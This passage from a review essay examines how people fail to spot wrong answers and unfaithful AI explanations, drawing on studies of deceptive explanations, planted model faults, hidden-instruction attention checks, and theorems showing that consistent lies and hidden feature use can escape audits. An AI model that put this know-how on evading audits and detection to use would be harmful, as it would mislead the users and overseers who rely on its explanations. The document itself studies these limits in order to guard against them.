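People seem to respond to whether a reason supports the answer. In a further analysis of the headline experiment, Danry and colleagues had GPT-4 estimate how strongly the public would think each deceptive reason supported its label. Reasons with stronger estimated support influenced people more, for both true and false headlines. GPT-4's estimates of how true the reason would seem made no significant difference. These results rest on only 28 headlines, but they count against the idea that a reason persuades people equally well whether or not it seems to support the answer.

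However, checking an explanation's logic offers only limited protection, because a valid argument can start from an invented fact. If Newsmax had been cutting back instead of expanding, the headline would have been false. A careful reader would find no flaw in the reasoning and could find the error only by looking up the company's plans. The law students who read misleading summaries of the bail model had the same problem.

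Prior knowledge seems more useful when people know the answer to the particular question. In the exam study, trust averaged 3.69 for wrong answers to easy questions and 4.98 for right ones. On hard questions, people trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones (by 0.20 points, p = .009). Self-rated knowledge of a topic, which didn't help with the headlines, is a much poorer guide to what someone can check.

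Results also varied widely between subjects.

| Subject | Trust in right answers | Trust in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Biology, medicine and health** | 4.76 | 5.10 |
| **Business and management** | 4.56 | 5.07 |
| **Mathematics and logic** | 4.98 | 3.95 |
| **Politics and history** | 5.00 | 3.71 |

According to Fan and colleagues, people trusted wrong answers less in mathematics, law and history because they could follow the reasoning. That makes sense for mathematics, but answering a history question usually depends on knowing what happened. Most adults probably know more history than medicine, so knowledge better explains why participants trusted wrong history answers less. The participants weren't medical professionals, and clinicians might react differently to misleading explanations.

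The effect of fluency is less clear, because none of these researchers varied the quality of the writing while keeping the argument the same. In the headline experiment, deceptive reasons for rejecting true headlines worked better when they were shorter and easier to read, but neither length nor readability made a significant difference for false headlines. Better writing may also explain the higher trust in wrong medical answers, if the right answers had plainer explanations. It's unclear whether they did, because Fan and colleagues define the explanations for right answers as ordinary ones in one part of their paper but elsewhere describe both kinds as using the same template.

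Of these studies, only the headline experiment compared wrong answers with and without written reasons. In it, the AI's verdict alone swayed people about three times as much as the reasons did. Someone who doesn't know the answer may treat the verdict itself as evidence. If so, even spotting every bad argument would remove only part of the error. Showing her arguments for both answers might help more, because she would at least learn that the verdict is open to dispute.

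## Do experts notice more than laypeople?

Someone can be an expert on the subject of a decision or on machine learning, and the two kinds of knowledge help with different things. An experienced loan officer knows which applicants tend to repay, while a data scientist knows how models produce scores and how the software that explains those scores can go wrong.

Subject knowledge helps people catch false statements about a case, and probably wrong answers too. It doesn't let them see what the model computed, and it can make them more likely to accept an unfaithful explanation that gives the reason they would have given. Knowledge of machine learning seems to make people more cautious, but there is little evidence that it helps them tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. Earlier results are consistent with this. Neuroscientists were not swayed by irrelevant neuroscience, but experience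 with AI didn't help people find the sentence that mattered in a model's reasoning.

### Data scientists with the wrong charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied eleven data scientists at a large technology company. They planted faults in American census data from 1994, then trained models on it to predict who earned more than $50,000. For example, they changed the ages of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions spike at that age. Each data scientist then explored the data and a model using one of two popular tools that chart how much each input contributes to the predictions.

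The participants answered questions aimed at six problems, and the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. On average, people found 2.5 of the six. Even this figure is generous, because some questions nearly revealed the problem. Ten of the 11 participants doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work today, but the researchers had asked them directly whether it would. Eight recognised that 20 misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve the model. The other four problems were hidden in the data, and participants noticed them only 11 times out of a possible 44. One participant saw the spike at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

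Those charts were accurate, so the data scientists were missing faults that faithful explanations had shown them. A follow-up survey tested unfaithful charts on 197 people with machine-learning experience. The researchers showed 97 of them charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. The other 100 saw the real charts.

People who saw the rearranged charts were significantly less confident that the model was reasonable. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how reasonable they found the explanations, how ready they thought the model was for deployment, or how often they voiced suspicion of the tool, which was rare in both groups. Those who saw the rearranged charts apparently noticed something odd and blamed the model rather than the charts. This was a reasonable mistake, because they couldn't run the model themselves, and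 an accurate chart of a bad model would have looked just as odd.

Kaur and colleagues also found that people with more machine-learning experience were less inclined to deploy the model, and suggest that experience gave some protection against the nonsensical charts. But their analysis combines people who saw real charts with people who saw rearranged ones, so it shows only that experienced people were more cautious in general. That caution was justified, since the data contained the planted faults whichever charts people saw.

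Experience with machine learning doesn't guarantee that someone can read an explanation either. Only 5.6% of participants accurately described what the scores on a chart of a single prediction represented, and more than half showed no understanding of them. Many thought the scores were the model's predictions.

### A pattern nobody had mentioned

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could discover that a model relied on something irrelevant. Their flawed models had learned to associate one category with an artificial pattern, such as a text tag, stripes or a blurred background. Adding the pattern to a picture from another category made these models switch to the associated category more than 85% of the time.

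In the user study, 200 people assessed models that identified dog breeds. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. All participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group that models might rely on misleading patterns and did not warn the other. Some participants saw heat maps, some saw scores for how much the model relied on named concepts, and some saw the training pictures that had most influenced a prediction. The table gives median ratings.

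| | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No explanation** | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| **Heat map** | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| **Concept scores** | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **Influential training pictures** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no type of explanation brought the flawed model's median rating below the midpoint. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explanations were ineffective when people didn't know what to look for. That conclusion is slightly too harsh, because people who saw heat maps or concept scores rated the flawed model a point below the sound one, so some probably noticed something odd. But a rating of 3 isn't a rejection, and medians can't show how many people identified the pattern.

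The typical participant decided against the flawed model only when given both a warning and concept scores. That combination is hard to arrange in practice because concept scores cover only the concepts someone has chosen to test. Someone has to suspect that a model relies on stripes, for example, before the scores can reveal it.

More training in machine learning might not have helped much, because the explanations were poor evidence. A heat map can mark a tag only on a picture that contains one, so an engineer who inspects only pictures without tags won't see one marked. In separate tests without participants, the researchers found that heat maps also tended to mark the tag when the model wasn't using it. Even an engineer who knew to look for the tag could therefore have rejected a sound model.

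### Matching the textbook

Doctors can judge whether a heat map marks the right part of a lung, but doing so may distract them from whether the map is faithful. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) separated the two questions in a study of 22 computer science students and 22 doctors. Participants imagined advising an organisation on which image classifiers to adopt, and the researchers told them that every classifier was 97% accurate.

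For each classifier, participants saw a picture with a highlighted region and a faithfulness score between 0 and 1. The researchers defined the score as the share of slightly altered inputs for which the explanation, treated as a simple model, gives about the same output as the real model. They invented the classifiers, drew the highlights by hand on either the right or the wrong part of the picture, and assigned scores that were very high or very low. Participants did not have to detect unfaithfulness themselves, since they could read it from the score.

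One task was to distinguish pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, with the doctors as the experts. Another was to distinguish male from female monarch butterflies. For this task the students were the experts, because the researchers taught only them the difference. Ratings ran from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend), and the table shows how much each change raised them on average.

| | X-rays: students | X-rays: doctors | Butterflies: untaught doctors | Butterflies: taught students |
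|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Right place instead of wrong, high score** | 0.23 | 1.81 | −0.10 | 1.50 |
| **Right place instead of wrong, low score** | 0.00 | 1.11 | 0.25 | 1.05 |
| **High score instead of low, right place** | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| **High score instead of low, wrong place** | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

The doctors' ratings depended mainly on the location of the highlight when they judged X-rays and on the score when they judged butterflies. After a short lesson on butterflies, the students rated them much as the doctors had rated X-rays. This suggests that subject knowledge, and not something else about doctors, led people to rely on the highlight's location.

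Han and colleagues conclude that experts trust an explanation when it matches what they know, while laypeople base their trust on faithfulness. The evidence about laypeople is weaker, because it comes only from the doctors' ratings of the butterfly classifiers. The students' ratings of the X-ray classifiers barely changed with the faithfulness score, and neither change was significant. The doctors didn't entirely ignore the score on X-rays. When the highlight was in the right place, a high score raised their ratings by 0.82 points, although this missed the researchers' strict threshold for significance (p = .0026).

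The second row of the table shows the doctors' mistake. They rated models 1.11 points higher when a highlight with a very low score was in the right place. A faithful explanation that marks the wrong part of the lung gives a doctor good reason to reject the model, but a highlight that scores this low reveals almost nothing about the model, so its location should make no difference.

An expert can make this mistake because she knows what the evidence for the answer should be. A doctor has learned that pneumonia shows up as a white patch in the lung, so when a heat map marks the patch, she can easily conclude that the model reasons as she does. But she can't tell from her training whether the model used the patch or a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray. A beginner has no expectation for the map to match. At the bank, the most experienced loan officer may be the most likely to believe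 the false letter about debts, because she has seen so many applicants who really did owe too much.

Han and colleagues praise laypeople for focusing on faithfulness, but the untaught doctors used the faithfulness score badly too. A high score means that the explanation describes the model accurately, which isn't evidence that the model is good. The score affected these doctors most when the explanation highlighted the wrong part of the butterfly. Because they didn't know which part was right, a high score made them more willing to recommend the classifier, even though it was stronger evidence that the classifier relied on the wrong part.

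### Doctors and wrong advice

Experts should have a clearer advantage in spotting wrong answers, since they can check the answer against the case. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave skin photographs and AI advice to 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians. The laypeople decided whether each photograph showed melanoma, a skin cancer, or a harmless mole, while the physicians had the harder task of naming the condition. The advice was right about 80% of the time. It came either alone or with a heat map, similar pictures or an explanation written by a language model.

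Wrong advice from the AI lowered the laypeople's accuracy by 14.6 percentage points on its own and by 21.1 points with a written explanation, a significant difference (p = .035). It changed the physicians' accuracy by at most about two points, whatever came with it. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their training and resisted the AI's errors.

That conclusion goes further than the data. Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so they had little accuracy to lose. A physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis is marked wrong both times, so her accuracy doesn't change. To show resistance to the AI's errors, the researchers would have to count how often physicians adopted its wrong answers.

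The researchers compared the physicians with 320 medical students on the same task. The share of "deferential" participants, meaning those who were right only on cases where the AI was also right, was about seven percentage points higher among the students (p = .037). But people could get this label without following the AI. Each participant saw only two or three wrong predictions, and someone who is right 11.5% of the time without advice would miss all of those cases about three times in four. The difference may therefore only mean that the students knew less about skin disease.

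In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports Xu's suggestion that clinicians catch bad explanations because they already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it. This probably happens with familiar diseases, but in this experiment the diagnosis physicians had in mind was usually wrong.

Other studies show that explanations can also mislead people with medical training. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The cases were split equally between no explanation, a heat map, written text, and both text and a heat map. The text led to significant over-reliance, but less so when combined with a heat map.

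The explanations came from a model that first chose a finding and then justified it in language learned from radiologists' reports. This model is a real version of the generator that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined. Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct, but they did not rate how faithful it was.

Clinicians did respond to these differences in clinical correctness. When the AI was wrong, a poor explanation helped them see the mistake, while a mostly correct one led them to agree. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and a highly rated explanation persuaded people to accept that diagnosis. When the AI was right, a poor explanation could lead them to reject the right answer. Recognising false clinical statements therefore helped only when the AI's advice was also wrong.

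In Morrison and colleagues' bird experiment, incorrect explanations reportedly misled people who knew little about birds, which fits the idea that subject knowledge helps. But Kayser and colleagues point out that the experiment classed explanations only as correct or incorrect, and didn't class them at all when the advice was wrong. The experiment therefore can't show whether bird experts would resist a wrong identification supported by true statements about the bird.

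Clinicians can also miss a fault that a heat map makes visible. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases and chest X-rays of patients with breathing failure. Their diagnoses were right 73.0% of the time without AI. Some then saw predictions from deliberately biased models, such as one that overdiagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older. These predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points on their own and by 9.1 points with heat maps that marked irrelevant parts of the X-ray.

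The maps may have helped a little, since the plausible range for their effect runs from 2.7 points of harm to 7.2 points of benefit. Even a 7.2-point benefit would leave much of the damage in place. These clinicians knew where pneumonia appears on an X-ray, as did the doctors in Han and colleagues' study, who rated models much lower when the highlights were in the wrong place. The results may differ because Han and colleagues asked people to assess a model, which directs attention to the explanation, while Jabbour and colleagues asked them to diagnose a patient.

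### Judgments without a right answer

Some experts make decisions that have no textbook answer, such as which new ideas to support. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2024) ran a field experiment in which 228 people (72 experts and 156 community screeners) screened 48 entries to a competition for ideas to improve global health. Some worked alone, some saw recommendations from GPT-4, and some also read its written reasons.

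For objective criteria, the written reasons did not significantly change how often people followed GPT-4's recommendations. For subjective criteria, people followed them 12 percentage points more often when they came with reasons. Lane and colleagues found the same pattern among experts and non-experts, but each experimental group can have had only about 24 experts, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between experts and non-experts.

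Following the advice more often would help if the advice were right. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that a later version of the paper compared the screeners' decisions with those of an independent expert panel. The recommendations alone improved decisions, but adding reasons did not, and the reasons led screeners to reject more ideas that the panel would have advanced.

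Mouse movements in the original experiment suggest why experts had so little advantage on the subjective criteria. People who engaged more closely with a recommendation to fail an entry on an objective criterion overruled it more often, especially when it came with reasons. On subjective criteria, people who engaged more closely agreed more often. A screener can check an objective claim against the entry itself, but even an expert can check a claim that an idea isn't innovative enough only against her own opinion, which she may still be forming as she reads.

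## Why do people miss the problem?

Suppose a loan officer believes the bank's false letter about an applicant's debts. She may have barely glanced at it, or she may have read it closely and believed it because it sounded right. Or perhaps nothing in the letter or the file could have shown her that it was false.

Whether more effort would help her depends on why she missed the problem. If she only glanced at the letter, reading it carefully should help. If it convinced her because it sounded right, rereading it probably won't change her mind, but trying to predict the model's next decision might. If the file doesn't contain the evidence, studying it harder can't help, and she needs other files or access to the model.

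### Explanations that go unread

Spillner and colleagues accidentally found evidence of skimming in their 2025 study of ways to present feature attributions. Each participant judged 15 university students. For each student, they read a table of facts, such as grades and debts, and guessed whether the student would graduate or drop out. They then saw an AI's prediction, with or without an explanation, and gave a final answer.

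In one explanation shown to some participants, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the answer that went against both the data and the AI. Of the 137 people who saw this explanation and passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction. In 44.8% of all cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

Both figures probably exaggerate how little people read. The researchers admit that they hid the instruction too well. They also put it in the easiest case of the set, where everyone's first answer was right and the AI agreed with it. People generally took about half as long over their final answer when the AI agreed with them, so they had the least reason to read this explanation. The test counted only people who followed the instruction, so someone who read it but took it for a software fault counted as having missed it. The median time for all final answers,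 including those from people who saw no explanation, was 5.9 seconds, so the 44.8% in the five-second figure probably includes those people too.

Skimming also hurt participants' scores very little. The AI was right about 73% of the time, so anyone who copied its answers would have scored about the same. Participants scored 65.5% with their first answers and 72.3% with their final ones.

Slower answers were no more accurate. Final answers given within two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, and those that took more than 20 seconds were right 66.8% of the time. People probably spend longer on cases they find hard, so this doesn't show that reading is useless.

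The written explanations give a better reason to doubt that more reading would help. They held people's attention about four times as long as a bare prediction. When participants with no AI experience got written explanations and their first answer differed from the AI's, they switched to its answer 76.7% of the time if it was right and 73.3% if it was wrong. The text was persuasive, but it hardly helped them tell good advice from bad. People with AI experience switched less often and more selectively (51.1% when the AI was right, 36.9% when it was wrong). Spillner and colleagues describe these subgroup differences but don't test them. They also used a different version of the AI for the written explanations than for the bare predictions, so the text may not be the only reason people switched.

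Skimming explains some of the failures in other experiments. Most people who saw random citations in a chatbot's answers never looked at any of the addresses, and people at the copier may have agreed without listening closely. But skimming can't explain why misleading summaries of the bail model persuaded the law students, who had clearly read the rules.

### Feeling that one understands

The doctors who judged X-ray classifiers also paid attention, but mainly to whether the highlights looked plausible. A plausible explanation can also leave people thinking they understand more than they do. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, after experiments by Rozenblit and Keil (2002). According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper or a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations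 of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they wrote the explanations. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than that of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

People may miss the problem because they answer an easier question than the one they were asked. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that they confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Similarly, a loan officer who knows that a model screens out risky applicants could think she knows how it decides who is risky. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that trust in a source can make a shallow explanation seem deep.

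*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) looked for the same illusion in users of an AI system. The researchers' model used seven facts about a borrower and a loan to predict the risk of default. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests with the predicted risks, and coloured cells showed how far each fact had raised or lowered the prediction. Participants could also call up new requests or invent a borrower and see the result. At each stage they rated how well they understood the model, from 1 to 7. The researchers ran the study online with 107 people and by video call with 40 others, whom a moderator guided through the tasks.

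| Average self-rating | Online | With a moderator |
|---|---|---|
| **After seeing predictions only** | 4.33 | – |
| **After exploring the explanations** | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| **After writing down how the model works** | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| **After taking a test** | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| **After seeing their test results** | 3.64 | 3.73 |

People's ratings didn't fall when they took the test, only when they saw their results. On six of the eight questions, they predicted which of five ranges the model's risk estimate would fall into. On the other two, they picked which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest predicted risk. The online group got 2.66 questions right on average and the moderated group got 2.85, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. People had learned or could work out something about the model, but much less than they expected.

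The size of the illusion is uncertain. The researchers told participants that a rating of 4 meant understanding which facts mattered more than others, and someone could know that and still fail to predict a borrower's risk to within 20 percentage points. Part of the drop may therefore reflect disappointment with a low score on a hard test. Participants also took no test before seeing the explanations, so the study can't show whether their real understanding rose along with their ratings.

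The explanations in this study were untampered and came from a standard attribution method applied to a working model. If people overestimate what they have learned from a genuine explanation, they can easily do so with a false one, and someone who thinks she understands the model has little reason to look for faults. Fluent text may strengthen this impression of understanding. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that adding explanations written by a language model to charts of an AI's decisions raised people's trust and their sense of understanding, though Chromik and colleagues found that sense to be unreliable.

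Their results also give some idea of how much effort helps. The moderated group explored the explanations for 9.8 minutes on average, compared with 3.8 minutes for the online group, and spent longer writing down how the model worked. Writing significantly lowered the moderated group's ratings, as it had for Rozenblit and Keil's participants, but had no significant effect online. The moderated group's predictions were also slightly closer, off by 1.07 ranges on average instead of 1.22. The extra time may explain this small improvement, but so may the moderator or differences between the two groups of recruits.

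### Evidence that isn't there

Sometimes even a careful and sceptical reader has nothing to go on. *Deceptive AI Explanations*, by Schneider, Meske and Vlachos, examines when this happens. A dishonest provider can alter the model's prediction, the explanation or both, which gives four combinations. Here they are for the bank:

| | The bank reports the model's real decision | The bank changes the decision |
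|---|---|---|
| **Explanation fits how the model weighs the facts** | The model rejected the applicant over her postcode, and the letter blames her postcode | The model approved her, but an employee who dislikes her reports a rejection and lists whatever counted against her |
| **Explanation misstates how the model weighs the facts** | The model rejected her over her postcode, but the letter blames her debts | The model approved her, but the employee reports a rejection and invents a reason |

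Their experiment tested the top right-hand combination, an altered prediction with a supporting explanation. The paper swaps two labels between its diagram and its text, so readers can easily mistake this for a test of false reasons for right answers. The model classified film reviews as positive or negative and was right 87% of the time. Participants saw each review with the model's prediction and highlights on the words that supported it. In the altered cases, the researchers reversed the prediction and highlighted words that supported the reversed one. For instance, they presented an enthusiastic review as negative and highlighted its one complaint about an actor.

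Schneider and colleagues recruited 200 people online, each of whom judged 25 reviews. After removing anyone who spent less than five seconds per question or always gave the same answer, they had 140 people and 3,500 answers. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the classification was correct. Agreement averaged 3.74 for the real verdicts and 3.58 for the reversed ones (p = 0.008). The researchers conclude that deceptive explanations often fool individuals, although people can detect them collectively.

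The tiny gap is surprising because participants could read the whole review. Anyone who did could usually tell whether the writer liked the film, and most of the reversed verdicts must have been wrong. Participants therefore seem more likely to have skimmed than to have lacked information, even though the researchers had excluded the fastest ones. The experiment also had no group that saw reversed verdicts without highlights, so it can't show that the explanations fooled people. And because participants were asked about the verdict, they were judging whether it was right, not whether the highlights were faithful.

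Two theorems in the same paper support the view that people miss the problem because they lack information. One proves that people who see only the inputs, the reported answers and the explanations cannot detect some false predictions. Suppose a model's answer to input x, written M(x), is either 0 or 1. A liar always reports the opposite, 1 − M(x), with reasons that support the false answer. An honest model trained on data with all the labels swapped would give the same answers and reasons as the liar, so nobody could tell the two apart from their output.

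People need outside knowledge to detect a consistent lie. Schneider and colleagues describe a system that calls every cat a dog and every dog a cat. For each cat, it gives the reasons that go with the label "dog". Someone who has never heard of cats or dogs could study thousands of these answers without finding a contradiction, but anyone who knows what a cat is would need only one answer to see that the system is wrong. They note that a similar result may hold for false explanations, for example if a provider reverses every score so that whatever counted for a decision appears to count against it.

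More encouragingly, the other theorem shows that if a provider hides a model's use of some feature, people can detect the omission by comparing two cases that differ only in that feature but got different decisions. For example, if the bank's letters never mention postcodes, two applicants who differ only in postcode and got different decisions could discover the omission by comparing their applications.

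| | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| **Income** | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| **Debts** | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| **Years in current job** | 5 | 5 |
| **Postcode** | Hers | A more typical one |
| **Decision** | Rejected, "because your debts are too high" | Approved |

The second applicant has the same debts and got the loan. Only the postcode differs, so it must have changed the decision. Neither applicant could have worked this out from her own letter.

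The argument holds only if the bank uses just these four facts and applies the same model to both applicants. If it also consulted a credit report, that could explain the difference. Approving both applicants would not prove that the bank ignored the postcode, which might still have raised the first one's risk score without pushing it over the limit. Two applicants who differ only in postcode may also never meet, or may not exist.

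*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares a remote AI service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away for their skin colour and gives a different reason. It proves that a user can't rely on a single explanation. The provider can make a discriminatory decision, then construct a harmless rule that gives the same answer for that person and present that rule as the explanation. The rule has to contradict the provider's decisions in some other cases, so campaigners can expose a bouncer by sending people who differ only in skin colour. But in a simulation, a user who searched a credit model's decisions for such contradictions had a low chance of finding one.

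Even when many customers' letters are pooled, they can contain too few similar cases to check an explanation. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies explanations that give a simple rule for cases similar to the customer's own. An auditor needs other cases from the same group, or neighbourhood, to check such a rule. The total number of cases needed to guarantee a reliable audit grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the share of all cases that fall inside the smallest neighbourhood. If that share is one in 1,000, a pool of 1,000 letters will contain on average only one case from that neighbourhood.

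Neighbourhoods can shrink very fast as the number of inputs grows. In an example that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed, a simple rule either gets at least a sixth of its neighbourhood wrong or covers at most 1/3ᵈ⁻¹ of all cases, where d is the number of inputs. That is one case in 27 with the bank's four inputs, and one in about 1.2 billion with 20. The problem may be milder in real data, and the researchers accept that explanations of small tables can be checked. But they expect it to be severe for images, and conclude that without access to the model, groups of users can never guarantee that a provider's explanations are honest.

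However, certifying that a bank hides nothing may take millions of letters, even though two applicants can, with luck, prove that it hid something. Even an explanation that passes the audit can mislead, because the audit checks only whether the rule predicts the decisions. The misleading summaries of the bail model predicted its decisions almost perfectly.

### What software can find

Schneider and colleagues also built programs to detect deception from many cases at once. They made false explanations by deleting the scores of chosen words or by multiplying every score by a random amount, and trained neural networks on examples labelled as honest or deceptive. When the changes were very slight, accuracy rarely passed 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the changes were large enough, it exceeded 90%. In the abstract, they report over 80% accuracy for seemingly minor deception, given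 enough knowledge of the subject, which here came from the labelled examples.

Another program worked without labels. The researchers trained 35 stand-in models to imitate the suspect model's decisions, explained each stand-in with a trusted method, and checked whether the suspect's explanations were unusually far from the stand-ins'. This reliably exposed even small omissions. Random distortions were harder to catch, and the program identified every deceptive model only when the distortions could change scores by up to 80%. The method requires a good guess about what kind of model the provider uses, and it fails when the stand-ins disagree so much that a false explanation doesn't stand out.

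These programs show that a large set of decisions and explanations can contain evidence of deception. A user with one letter doesn't have that evidence, so the programs' success doesn't mean she should have noticed the deception.

### Where more effort would help

More careful reading should help most with faults that are visible in the text or one click away, such as an empty reason or an irrelevant citation. It should also help people catch wrong answers they can check, as with the film reviews. There is no good direct test of this, because neither Spillner and colleagues nor Chromik and colleagues randomly assigned people to spend more time.

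When an explanation sounds right, the results suggest that testing one's understanding helps more than rereading. People who spent longer on a model's reasoning text were no better at identifying the sentence that mattered, and the written explanations of students' prospects took longest to read but persuaded people whether the AI was right or wrong. People became less sure that they understood the loan model after seeing their scores on a test of their understanding, but nobody checked whether this made them better at spotting false explanations.

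When the evidence is missing, people need new information. This fits a result in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, where arguments for and against an answer helped people who couldn't solve the problem themselves. It also fits the case of the model that predicted every Black man would fail the bar exam. Some people came to suspect that model after only eight predictions, probably because they could compare candidates.

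## What helps people tell the difference?

A loan officer may want help judging whether a rejected applicant would have repaid and, separately, whether the rejection letter gives the model's real reason. Nearly all the experiments on how to help people concern the first question. Researchers gave people opposing arguments, links to sources, simpler explanations or more money, and counted how many wrong answers they still accepted. A drop in that number shows better judgment only if people still accept the correct ones.

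### Arguments for and against

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, 125 high-school graduates judged whether DeepSeek-R1's answers were right, though they mostly couldn't check them. The problems came from a hard Indian entrance exam in maths, physics and chemistry. Each person saw eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

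The researchers put 25 people in each of five groups. The first group saw only the answer, the second also saw the model's full reasoning text, and the third saw a summary of that text. The fourth read an argument that the answer was right, which a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote afterwards. The fifth read two arguments by DeepSeek-V3, one for the answer and one against it, each up to 250 words long. In the table, "false trust" is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

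| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer only** | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| **Reasoning text** | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| **Summary of reasoning** | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| **Argument for** | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| **Arguments for and against** | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

The paper's figures don't support its conclusion that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who read the full reasoning text made as many correct judgments as those who read the two-sided arguments, and the gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was the same (about 21 percentage points). According to the abstract, reasoning text also raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but the rate for wrong answers hardly changed.

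People who read two-sided arguments accepted fewer wrong answers than people who read the reasoning text, but they also rejected more right ones. That trade-off is worthwhile when accepting a wrong answer would do serious harm.

Even this comparison is uncertain, because each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgments. The drop from 54.2% to 46.9% is only about one standard error, and the paper reports no significance tests for these results. On problems people said they couldn't solve, they were right 56.7% of the time with two-sided arguments, 58.9% with reasoning text and 46.7% with the answer alone, so having something to read may have helped them more than seeing both sides.

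The participants also said whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments, 72.4% of the two-sided ones, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the reasoning texts. Reasoning text may well be unfaithful, but the arguments that people rated above it couldn't report how DeepSeek-R1 had worked, because DeepSeek-V3 was given only the question and the answer when it wrote them. The one-sided arguments also produced the most false trust of the four kinds of text, though less than showing the answer alone.

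When people called a reasoning text helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged it correctly 55.8% of the time. When they called the text unhelpful, they accepted the answer 35.6% of the time and judged it correctly 66.7% of the time. People gave this rating after judging the answer, so they may have called the text unhelpful because they had already decided that the answer was wrong. These results therefore don't justify telling users to distrust reasoning that seems helpful.

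### Something to check the answer against

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of giving people links to sources. Its 308 participants each answered eight hard two-choice questions, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. A chatbot called Theta, which was right half the time, gave its answer alone, with an explanation, with sources, or with both. The last column averages participants' accuracy over Theta's right and wrong answers.

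| | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Own final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer only** | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| **Explanation** | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| **Sources** | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| **Explanation and sources** | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Showing sources without an explanation lowered people's agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and raised their agreement with right ones by 6. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers. With sources alone, people also spent about 11 seconds longer on right answers and 30 seconds longer on wrong ones. When answers came with neither sources nor an explanation, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones, probably because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

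Sources improved people's accuracy, but only from below the 50% expected from coin-flipping to slightly above it. Sources alone would also be a poor choice for a more accurate chatbot. If Theta had been right nine times in ten and people had behaved the same way, they would have got about 69% right with sources alone and 74% with both sources and an explanation.

Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. The people who chose to click may have been more careful to begin with. They still usually gave the wrong answer in these cases, even though the links, unlike the random citations described earlier, generally led to accurate and relevant pages.

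Contradictions within an explanation seemed to help too. Theta answered one question by saying that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, so the share is about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't. But the contradictions weren't deliberate, and only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had any, so those three questions may just have been easier. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions, but they didn't test this.

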